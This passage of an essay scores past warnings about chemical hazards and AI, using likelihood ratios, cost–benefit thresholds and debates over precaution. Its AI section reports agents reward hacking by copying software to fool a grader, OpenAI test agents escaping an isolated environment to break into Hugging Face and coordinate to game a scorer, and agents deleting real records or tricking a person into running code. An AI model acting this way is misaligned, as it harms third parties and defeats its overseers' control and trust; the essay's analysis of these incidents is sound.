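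A more serious problem is that Lawless collected public controversies, which leaves out warnings that received little attention. A reviewer of Mazur's book in *Choice*, a magazine for librarians, pointed out that nobody has done a comparable study of neglected warnings that later proved true. Mansfield Clark's private letter about leaded petrol in 1922 is one example. The missing warnings may also include many weak ones from scientists. Newspapers probably ignored most unconvincing research papers, but they could hardly ignore a cabinet secretary who told people not to eat cranberries. If so, newspapers had filtered the scientists' warnings in the sample more strictly than the official ones. Mazur's finding would still be useful to newspaper readers, who see only what editors select, but it would exaggerate how often warnings in scientific journals are right.

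The finding may also be weaker today. Few campaign groups in the period Lawless studied had scientists on staff, and the Natural Resources Defense Council was founded only in 1970. Later false alarms have come from respected institutions. Harvard researchers published the coffee study in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and the 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine with autism came from a London teaching hospital.

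### Twelve claims and six features

The table below makes a similar comparison of cases covered earlier. It describes six vindicated and six overblown claims as things stood in the year each became a public issue. A claim counts as vindicated only if researchers confirmed it, so if we included every later study, replication would predict the verdict perfectly by definition.

The features are:

- **Illness at high exposure:** the substance had already made heavily exposed people ill, though not necessarily with the disease in the claim.
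- **Replication:** at least two research teams had reported the harm, in people or animals.
- **Mechanism:** scientists could explain the main steps from ordinary exposure to the harm.
- **Persistence:** the substance lasts for years in the environment or the body.
- **Scientific source:** the warning first came from scientists or doctors, as opposed to officials, companies, lawyers or campaigners.
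- **Private industry concern:** companies had evidence of the harm, or serious worries about it, that the public did not know about.

A question mark means that the answer could reasonably be yes or no.

| Claim | Illness at high exposure | Replication | Mechanism | Persistence | Scientific source | Private industry concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vindicated** | | | | | | |
| Lead in petrol harms the public (1925) | Yes | No | ? | Yes | Yes | No |
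| Asbestos causes cancer (1964) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PCBs can cause cancer (1975) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benzene causes leukaemia (1977) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | ? |
| CFCs destroy ozone (1974) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PFOA can cause cancer (2001) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Overblown** | | | | | | |
| Cranberry residues could cause cancer (1959) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
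| Cyclamate causes bladder cancer (1969) | No | ? | ? | No | No | No |
| Saccharin causes cancer in people (1977) | No | Yes | No | No | ? | No |
| Love Canal residents had damaged chromosomes and more cancer (1980) | ? | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bendectin causes birth defects (1980) | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Coffee causes much of pancreatic cancer (1981) | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

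Some of these answers need explaining. In 1925 scientists knew that lead builds up in the body and poisons people, but not how small amounts affect the brain. Cyclamate's manufacturer and a government chemist had both found bladder cancers in rats, but they had fed the rats different things. Another government scientist, Marvin Legator, found that a breakdown product of cyclamate damaged rat chromosomes, which suggested how cyclamate might cause cancer. The best-known saccharin study came from a Canadian government laboratory, so its source was both scientific and official. The waste at Love Canal included benzene, which had made workers ill, but residents' exposures were much less certain. No scientific source is listed for the PFOA warning because residents and their lawyer brought it to public attention, although 3M and DuPont had each found tumours in rats.

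Because both groups contain six claims, dividing one count by the other gives the likelihood ratio. The ranges come from the question marks.

| Feature | Vindicated claims | Overblown claims | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness at high exposure | 4 | 0 or 1 | 4 or more |
| Replication | 4 | 1 or 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Mechanism | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 or more |
| Persistence | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Scientific source | 5 | 2 or 3 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
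| Private industry concern | 3 or 4 | 0 | Undefined |

Illness at high exposure is a good sign that a substance can do harm, but people often wrongly conclude that lower doses are safe. Mazur's *Why Worry about Trace Poisons?* describes Clarence Dally, who worked on an early X-ray device for Thomas Edison. The rays made Dally's hair fall out and ulcerated his hands, and he eventually died of cancer. People took such cases to mean that radiation causes cancer only at doses that also do visible damage. Operators who avoided burns thought they were safe, and some began each day by testing the machine on their own hands. Companies made much the same argument about lead, asbestos and benzene.

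Replication was a weaker predictor than one might expect, partly because several laboratories had repeated a finding about saccharin in rats that probably doesn't apply to people. The result for scientific sources agrees with Mazur's, but it isn't independent confirmation, because his cases also included cranberries and cyclamate. Private industry concern has no ratio because the denominator is zero. Statisticians sometimes avoid this problem by adding half a case to every count. Three of six then becomes 3.5 of 7, none of six becomes 0.5 of 7, and the ratio is 7, though it depends heavily on the added half case.

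The tables show how to compare features, but they don't prove that any feature predicts whether a warning is right. Twelve well-known cases are too few, and anyone choosing the cases and features today already knows the verdicts. Every vindicated claim has at least three of the six features and no overblown claim has more than two, which is suspiciously neat. Two other cases don't clearly fit this pattern. The claim that DDT harms birds, which proved right, had replication and persistence in its favour in 1962, but it had a third feature only if the known route from sprayed trees through earthworms to robins counts as a mechanism. The claim that moderately raised homocysteine causes heart attacks had at least three features (illness at very high levels, replication and a scientific source), yet it was mostly wrong.

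Multiplying the ratios together would also be a mistake. Suppose one new warning in five is right, and a new one concerns a persistent substance that has already made workers ill and has two studies against it. Multiplying 4, 4 and 5 gives 80, which would raise the chance that the warning is right from 20% to 95%. That calculation is valid only if having one feature does not make another more likely, both among true warnings and among false ones. But sick workers prompt doctors to do more studies, and a substance that stays in the body is easier to study, so multiplying may count the same fact two or three times.

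## When is it worth acting on an unconfirmed warning?

It can make sense to act on a warning that is probably false. Most people who insure their house against fire never have a fire, but insurance still makes sense because the premium is small compared with the price of the house. Whether to act on a warning depends on how strong the evidence is, how much harm acting could prevent, and what we would give up by acting.

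### The probability threshold

Suppose that acting on a warning costs C and completely prevents a harm H. Acting costs C whether or not the warning is right. Doing nothing costs H if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, so if the chance that it is right is p, doing nothing costs pH on average. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pH, which means:

p > C ÷ H

Weather forecasters have used this rule for decades. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists the ratio of cost to loss for several real decisions, including 0.03 for protecting drying raisins from rain and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A council with a ratio of 0.125 should grit whenever the chance of ice exceeds one in eight. When the chance is only just above that, gritting is still the right decision, even though it will prove unnecessary about seven times in eight.

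Suppose replacing a pesticide would cost $20 million, and the pesticide will do $200 million of harm if a warning about it is right. Replacing it is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 10% chance of being right (20 ÷ 200). If one such warning in five is right, acting on five of them costs $100 million and prevents, on average, $200 million of harm. Acting on all five is therefore better than acting on none, even though on average four of the replacements prove unnecessary.

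Real precautions rarely prevent all the harm, and replacements can do harm of their own. If the action prevents only a share e of the harm, and the replacement does an average harm of S, the rule becomes:

p > (C + S) ÷ (e × H)

| Assumption | Calculation | Act if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The action prevents all the harm | 20 ÷ 200 | 10% |
| It prevents 60% of the harm | 20 ÷ 120 | 17% |
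| It prevents 60%, and the replacement has a one in ten chance of doing $100 million of harm | (20 + 10) ÷ 120 | 25% |

A warning with a 20% chance of being right justifies action in the first two rows but not in the third.

Richardson notes that the rule assumes people can put a number on every consequence and care only about the long-run average. It is also harder to apply to chemical warnings than to weather forecasts, because forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past days and nobody has a comparable record for chemical warnings. If the chance that a warning is right could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, a threshold of 10% doesn't settle whether to act.

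False alarms can also make people ignore the next warning. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) shows that a forecaster whose audience reacts this way may do better with a threshold above C ÷ H. The same is probably true of officials who ask shoppers to avoid a food. Disbelief matters less for a ban, because manufacturers have to obey it whether or not they believe the warning.

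### Keeping options open

The rule so far treats the decision as final, but officials can often wait and learn more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can be a reason to restrict an activity even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Sunstein (2008) recounts their example in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, in which a government could preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers. The government can preserve the forest now and log it later, but not the reverse. Preserving it therefore has an extra benefit, called option value, because the government can still act on what it later learns about the forest's worth.

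The same reasoning applies to a new chemical that nobody can remove from the environment. Say the product is worth $100 million but has a 30% chance of doing $300 million of harm. The average harm is $90 million, so selling it now is worth $10 million on average. But suppose a three-year study would show for certain whether the chemical is harmful, and the delay would reduce the product's value by $20 million. The study has a 70% chance of clearing the chemical, which is then worth $80 million, and a 30% chance of finding harm, in which case nobody sells it. Waiting is therefore worth $56 million on average, or $46 million more than selling now.

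The case for waiting is weaker if the chemical breaks down quickly than if it persists. Selling it during the study would bring in the $20 million and, if it is dangerous, do, say, $30 million of harm before sales and harm both stopped. On average, selling the chemical while studying it is worth $67 million, which makes it the better choice.

Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to learn. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if the missing information can't be obtained. After 1926 American officials let companies keep selling leaded petrol without doing the long-term research, so exposure grew without any gain in knowledge.

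Precautions can be irreversible too. Sunstein points out that money spent on new equipment is usually gone even if the danger turns out to be small, so there may be "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A water company can't sell a filter plant for what it paid, and a school can't recover the cost of stripping out asbestos. In such cases option value can favour a smaller or later precaution. In the 1976 swine flu programme, the government could have kept its options open by making and storing the vaccine. Instead it vaccinated 40 million people, which could not be undone.

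### What have the two errors cost?

Estimates of what the Alar scare cost apple growers vary widely. In May 1989, the International Apple Institute, a growers' association, estimated that they had lost $50 million in sales and might lose another $50 million, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). That November, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported a US Department of Agriculture estimate that Washington state alone had lost $100 million. AgInfo's farm-radio report *Alar sixteen years later, Part two* (2005) gives an industry figure of $375 million but doesn't explain how it was calculated.

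Yet the Los Angeles Times article *Apple Growers Set Record Gross* (1989) reported that Washington's growers took in a record $493.6 million in the year of the scare. Industry leaders replied that prices had often fallen below the cost of production. Both can be true, because a large crop can bring in record revenue and still sell at a loss. The losses fell mostly on growers and did not last long.

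The estimates for lead are far larger. In 2002 Scott Grosse and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated what American children had gained from the fall in blood lead since 1976. They converted the fall into IQ points and the IQ points into lifetime earnings, which gave $110 billion to $319 billion for the children born in a single year. Even the highest Alar figure, about $520 million in the same year's money, is less than one two-hundredth of their low estimate. Removing lead from petrol produced only part of the gain, and the link between IQ and earnings is uncertain, but neither problem could explain a difference that large.

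In 1985 the EPA estimated that cutting the lead in petrol by about 90% would cost refiners roughly $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of about $7.8 billion. Most of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, and the link between lead and blood pressure was then a new and disputed finding. But the agency also expected drivers to save about $1.1 billion on maintenance and fuel, since lead corroded exhausts and spark plugs, so on its figures the cut was worth making even if lead in petrol harmed nobody.

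The largest known costs of PFAS are for cleanup. In 2023 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion. The products it gave up in 2000 had brought in about $320 million a year, or 2% of its sales. Adjusted for inflation, the settlement equals about 18 years of those sales. In January 2025 a group of European journalists working with scientists estimated that cleaning up PFAS in Europe would cost €95 billion over 20 years if emissions stopped and the work covered only the older compounds. If emissions continued and the work included newer compounds such as TFA, the estimate was about €2 trillion.

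A clean-up bill doesn't measure harm to health, however, and if low doses of PFAS prove harmless, much of this money will have been spent on a false alarm. In 2024 the EPA estimated that its limits on PFAS in drinking water would cost about $1.5 billion a year and bring benefits worth about the same, not counting some health effects it couldn't put a value on. Water suppliers expected the limits to cost roughly twice as much. The case for cleaning up PFAS is therefore much less clear-cut than the case for keeping them out of the water would have been.

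These comparisons don't show that missed hazards do more harm on average than false alarms, because lead is among the worst missed hazards on record, while Alar was a fairly minor scare and not clearly a false alarm. They do suggest why the worst cases of each differ so much. The apple market recovered after the scare ended, whereas every new car added to lead exposure for half a century.

### The dispute over precaution

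Supporters and critics of the precautionary principle often mean different rules by it. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stricter Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, calls for precaution against any threat of harm and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

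Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak version but argues that the strong one gives no guidance, because regulation carries risks too. His examples include drugs delayed by long testing and coal burned in place of nuclear power. Another is a proposal to cut the American limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of over $200 million a year. The cut might have saved more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. Sunstein cites estimates that society loses one life for every $7 million to $50 million it spends on regulation, because the spending leaves people poorer and therefore less healthy. At those rates, the arsenic rule would have caused between 4 and 29 deaths a year, so anyone determined to avoid every possible death could neither adopt it nor reject it.

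Sunstein says the link between income and health is disputed, but his logical point doesn't depend on it. The strong version in effect sets the threshold close to zero and ignores C and S. The weak version is compatible with the threshold rule, because it only forbids officials from requiring p to be close to 100%.

Defenders of precaution reply that the risks of acting and not acting are often unequal. Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a post by an advocacy group, makes this point and agrees that officials must weigh the risks of the alternatives. That is a fair answer to the claim that precaution leads to paralysis, but it gives up the strong version of the precautionary principle, since someone must then estimate which risk is larger.

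David Gee's chapter for the European Environment Agency, *More or less precaution?*, argues that late action on known hazards has led to millions of deaths. Only five of the agency's 34 case studies describe precautionary action, so they can't show what an average precaution costs or saves. Gee's explanation for the delays is more persuasive. Companies bear little of the harm they cause, so they weigh a warning differently from everyone else. In the pesticide example, suppose a company had to pay the whole $20 million cost of acting but bore only a tenth of the harm, which is also $20 million. Its threshold would be 20 ÷ 20, or 100%, so it would gain nothing by acting even if it was certain that the warning was right.

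Aaron Wildavsky favoured what he called resilience over anticipation. In an Econlib article, he and his son wrote that anticipating a harm requires knowing what it will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse, which is often impossible. A resilient society instead builds up wealth, knowledge and organisation, and uses them to recover from whatever goes wrong, including dangers that nobody predicted.

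Resilience worked well against the corn blight of 1970, which everyone could see and farmers soon recovered from. It worked badly for lead because the damage was hard to notice and children could not recover from it. Wealth and scientific skill eventually helped researchers find the harm, but only after two generations had breathed the fumes. Anticipation can also require less knowledge than Wildavsky supposed. Molina and Rowland only partly explained how CFCs destroy ozone, but they correctly identified the remedy, which was to stop releasing CFCs.

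### Replacement chemicals

If bans usually led to equally harmful replacements, Sunstein and Wildavsky would be right to doubt most bans. This has happened. In 1977, after Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames warned about the flame retardant in children's pyjamas, the American government banned it. Some manufacturers switched to a close relative that contained chlorine instead of bromine. A year later, Blum, Ames and a colleague reported that the replacement also caused mutations in bacteria. Manufacturers took it out of pyjamas, but others put it in furniture foam. In 2011 Heather Stapleton and colleagues found it in about a third of the foam samples they took from baby products, and California listed it as a carcinogen.

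In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies of bisphenols S and F, which many companies had used to replace bisphenol A in products labelled "BPA-free". They concluded that both affected hormones about as strongly as bisphenol A, so the label was a poor reason to feel safer. Because most of the studies used cells, they don't show that any of the three chemicals harms people at ordinary doses.

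In 2021 the EPA set a safe daily dose for GenX, the replacement for PFOA, at about a seventh of the one it then used for PFOA, which made GenX look worse. In 2024 it reversed the comparison by cutting the PFOA dose to a hundredth of the GenX dose. GenX also leaves the body much faster, so it is probably an improvement, though it has polluted drinking water as well.

Other replacements were clearly safer. In 2001 IARC's panel moved two asbestos substitutes, ordinary glass wool and rock wool insulation, from "possibly carcinogenic" to "not classifiable", partly because their fibres dissolve in the lungs much faster than asbestos does. Sunstein does mention that substitutes for asbestos carry risks. Some American refiners replaced lead with the additive MTBE, which leaked into groundwater and made it taste foul, but nobody has found that it did harm on anything like the scale of lead.

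A replacement may also fail to do the job. In 1996 South Africa stopped spraying houses with DDT against malaria and switched to another class of insecticide, but one of the main mosquito species was resistant to it. Malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000, though resistance to the usual malaria drug also contributed. The government then brought back DDT and introduced better drugs, and cases fell sharply. This case fits Sunstein's view that a DDT ban can be right for rich countries and wrong for some poor ones. The government could correct its mistake because DDT was still available.

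Unlike the substitutes for asbestos and lead, the replacement flame retardants and bisphenols were close chemical relatives of the originals, so they were likely to share whatever made the originals harmful. If the replacement in the pesticide example did 80% as much harm as the original whenever the warning was right, switching would prevent only $40 million of harm. The threshold for switching would then be 20 ÷ 40, or 50%, instead of 10%. Testing the replacement first, or restricting the whole chemical family as the European Union proposes to do for PFAS, would avoid much of this problem.

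Sometimes a chemical needs no replacement. In 2013 California changed its fire-safety test for furniture from an open-flame test to a smouldering test, which manufacturers could pass without adding flame retardant to the foam.

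## Which warnings about AI can be scored so far?

Most warnings about AI are too recent or too vague to score. A warning is easiest to check if it names a harm, a scale and a date. Without a date, later events can confirm it but rarely refute it, because supporters can say the harm is still to come. The verdicts are the same four used for chemicals and are current as of late November 2026.

### GPT-2 and fake text

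In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. It held back the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists harms including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. The company did not say how large these harms would be or when they would occur, and it said it was not sure the decision was right. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an article urging the company to publish the model, attributes the stronger phrase "too dangerous to release" to media coverage.

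OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019, when the company reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Misuse was possible, since extremism researchers had shown that they could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. But readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 they gave a version half its size that was already public.

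OpenAI's caution may help explain why the first nine months were quiet, although *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that five other groups had replicated the full model. But that caution can't explain why no large-scale misuse of GPT-2 seems to have come to light after November, when anyone could download it. So the claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release was overblown. OpenAI's broader warning that people would use large language models to produce deceptive text at scale proved right about later models. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, had found more than 1,000 sites that published AI-written articles with little human oversight.

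### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

In December 2023 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation" in the coming American presidential election, though he hoped to be wrong. Other commentators warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) could decide elections in 2024.

Some people did use deepfakes to deceive voters. In January 2024 a political consultant arranged calls to thousands of people in New Hampshire in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI fakes had measurably changed the result of the American election, though it warned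 that there was too little data to be sure.

Safeguards may have helped a little. American regulators banned AI voices in automated calls soon after the New Hampshire incident, and OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused about 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the vote, though other programs readily made such pictures. The warning was partly right, because deepfakes did appear, but there is no good evidence that they decided a national election in 2024.

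### Systems that pursue the score

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues warned that a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might "disable its vision so that it won't find any messes". Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. The paper did not predict the problem's scale or when it would appear.

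The warning has proved right. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, described below, states that reward hacking occurs in all current leading language models. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on its own) to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original and copied it. The automated grader rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested that such rewards helped cause the July incident.

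### The Hugging Face incident

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that breaking into computers and gathering resources would help a machine achieve almost any goal. Without special precautions, he wrote, even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off and "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself". He did not say when this would happen or on what scale.

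In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave agents exercises in exploiting software flaws in a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the exercises were impossible, but the agents kept trying and discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. Some then got onto the internet, found login details that people had accidentally made public, and used them to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran programs on its systems and copied some of its private code. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

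OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, though some were after particular solutions. The numbers are approximate because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

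OpenAI's own figures also suggest that the agents attacked because they could not pass honestly. The 898 exercises included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved exercise was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Omohundro was right that an AI system might break into other people's computers while pursuing an unrelated goal. These agents' behaviour was less surprising than his chess robot's, because OpenAI had told them to hack something. But nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face, and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. The incident is weaker evidence for his other predictions, such as that machines will resist being turned off.

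OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. In its preliminary experiments, which METR did not check, the instructions and software it uses in its products made such break-ins over 100 times less likely. Human oversight also failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. On 27 June, for example, staff traced an alarm to the hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it.

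Other companies' agents have also exceeded their authority. *'Significant loss of control'* (Hindustan Times) reports that an Anthropic model deleted records at a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents in British government tests tried to trick a person into running malicious code. It is much less certain how often this happens. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the month to 7 August, above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March, but such counts also rise when more people look for incidents.

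### Cyberattacks by criminals and states

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI "will almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks" over the next two years. The warning specified a harm and a period but did not quantify the increase.

Attackers did use AI in that period. In November 2025 Anthropic said a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. The group got into only a few of the organisations, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. Anthropic closed the accounts it identified, which may have limited the damage.

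The warning that attackers would use AI has proved right, but whether AI has made attacks more common overall is unresolved. The British centre dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, but many of the worst attacks used ordinary methods such as deceiving help-desk staff. OpenAI's report on the July incident contains a newer warning, that attackers will use large groups of cooperating agents, which is too recent to score.

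### Help for novices in biology

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate committee that there was a substantial risk of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks" within two to three years. He named a harm and a date, and "many more actors" gives a rough idea of scale. The three years ended in July 2026 without a known attack of this kind. The lack of an attack is weak evidence against his warning, because he was predicting what AI would make possible, and few people would attempt such an attack even if they could.

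The best evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run between June and August 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks similar to the steps in making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models.

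| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The main result was therefore null. The difference in cell culture could plausibly have been due to chance, although the group with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

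The researchers used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so safeguards can't explain the result. But so few people finished that the trial would more likely than not have missed a doubling of the completion rate. It also didn't include trained biologists or 2026 models, which no comparable published trial appears to have tested. The result counts against the claim that mid-2025 models turned novices into capable virologists, but Amodei's warning is unresolved. Outside the trial, companies' filters may have stopped some people from getting help.

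### Entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could "wipe out roughly 50 percent of all entry-level white-collar ...", in the wording of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). He specified a harm, a scale and a date, so this will be one of the easier warnings to score in 2030.

The Stanford economists have tracked American payroll records since 2025. Their latest update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. That gap combines an 11% fall in the more exposed occupations since November 2022 with 10% growth in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), so it doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs had disappeared.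 Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

Critics have proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. That explanation looks less likely now, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remained after the Stanford team controlled for rates. The team itself raised more serious doubts. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys.

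Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) describes European studies that disagree. Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the 27 member states. Between 2022 and 2025 the hiring rate fell from 17.9% to 15.9% for young people and from 10.2% to 8.9% for those aged 30 to 49, so the proportional fall was slightly larger for the older group. Eurofound counted everyone aged 15 to 29 as young, so a problem confined to recent graduates could have been hard to see.

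Amodei's warning is unresolved. The American gap grew by four percentage points in 11 months. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, well short of half, even if AI caused all of it. AI's effect could be larger than this projection if AI spreads faster, or smaller if something else caused part of the gap.

### Human extinction

In a September 2026 post quoted by Hindustan Times, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of the chance that AI kills everyone, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The harm, scale and date are clear, but if the warning proved right, nobody would be alive to record it.

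Survival would not refute it either. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or zero. If people are still here in 2036, the chance that the 10% estimate was correct falls only from 50% to 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9). One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot". The attack supports the narrower claim that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes, but it is little help in estimating the chance that they will kill everyone.

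### The verdicts

| Warning | Harm named? | Scale named? | Date named? | Did safeguards reduce the harm? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 is too dangerous to release in full (2019) | Yes | No | No | Not after November 2019 | Overblown |
| People will use language models to produce deceptive text at scale (2019) | Yes | No | No | Possibly | Vindicated for later models |
| Deepfakes will flood and perhaps decide elections (2023) | Yes | Roughly | 2024 | Possibly a little | Partly right |
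| AI systems will pursue the score instead of the goal (2016) | Yes | No | No | Partly | Vindicated |
| AI systems will break into other machines (2008) | Yes | No | No | Probably, in ordinary products | Vindicated where safeguards were off |
| Attackers will use AI, making attacks more common and more harmful (2024) | Yes | No | Early 2026 | Possibly | Use vindicated, overall effect unresolved |
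| AI will enable many more people to carry out biological attacks (2023) | Yes | Roughly | Mid-2026 | Possibly, but not in the trial | Unresolved |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs (2025) | Yes | Yes | 2030 | No sign of it | Unresolved |
| AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone (2026) | Yes | Yes | 2036 | Unknown | Unresolved |

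## How far does the chemical record apply to AI?

Several writers have compared AI with substances that companies sold widely before the public knew what harm they did. The comparison works well for some features associated with accurate chemical warnings, such as persistence, and badly for others, especially dose. Another difference is that the makers of asbestos and PFAS denied that their products were dangerous, whereas several leading AI companies are issuing the warnings themselves.

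### Asbestos, PFAS and tobacco

"I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos," the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain told his university's Berkman Klein Center (2019). He meant that AI spreads widely without anyone deciding to install it, and that people may regret this when it is too late to remove. In The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023), he added that when he chatted with an airline online, he couldn't tell how much of the other side was human and how much was machine. He also called himself an optimist, and his comparison is about how hard a mistake would be to undo rather than how likely AI is to prove harmful.

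The chemical record fits some uses of AI better than others. A company that rents out a model over the internet can change or withdraw it for every customer at once, which asbestos makers could not do with asbestos already installed in ceilings. But a bank that has dismissed the staff who did the work before may be unable to manage without the model.

The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS and warns mainly of small harms that add up. A hiring program that always ranks certain people slightly lower may do as much damage as one that rejects them outright, but the harm is harder to see, and no single applicant could prove it. Lead did this kind of harm, and researchers found it only by comparing large groups of children. The essay's history of PFAS is less reliable, because it repeats the unconfirmed link with birth defects.

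Its main lesson comes from a 1983 report by the US National Research Council. In the 1970s, American agencies had drawn very different risk estimates from the same studies because they extrapolated differently. The report told them to separate risk assessment (how large the harm is and how certain we are) from risk management (what to do about it). The essay argues that AI developers now blur the two, since the choice of test can determine in advance that a model will be judged fit for release. The essay acknowledges that separating them would make such choices visible but would not end the arguments about how to extrapolate.

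*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares the arguments instead of the products. It quotes three calls for more evidence without attribution and invites readers to guess which one concerns AI. The first is from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the second from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill. The three are strikingly similar, but that doesn't show that the warnings about AI are right. Companies also demanded better evidence against saccharin and Bendectin, with some justification.

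Casper and colleagues are more persuasive about where evidence comes from. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. If governments wait for evidence that only developers can gather and that developers don't have to publish, they may wait forever. American officials waited for evidence in this way over leaded petrol after 1926. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI rules to help people identify and study risks. Such rules are far less burdensome than a ban, so even a fairly small chance of serious harm would justify them.

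### What corresponds to each predictor?

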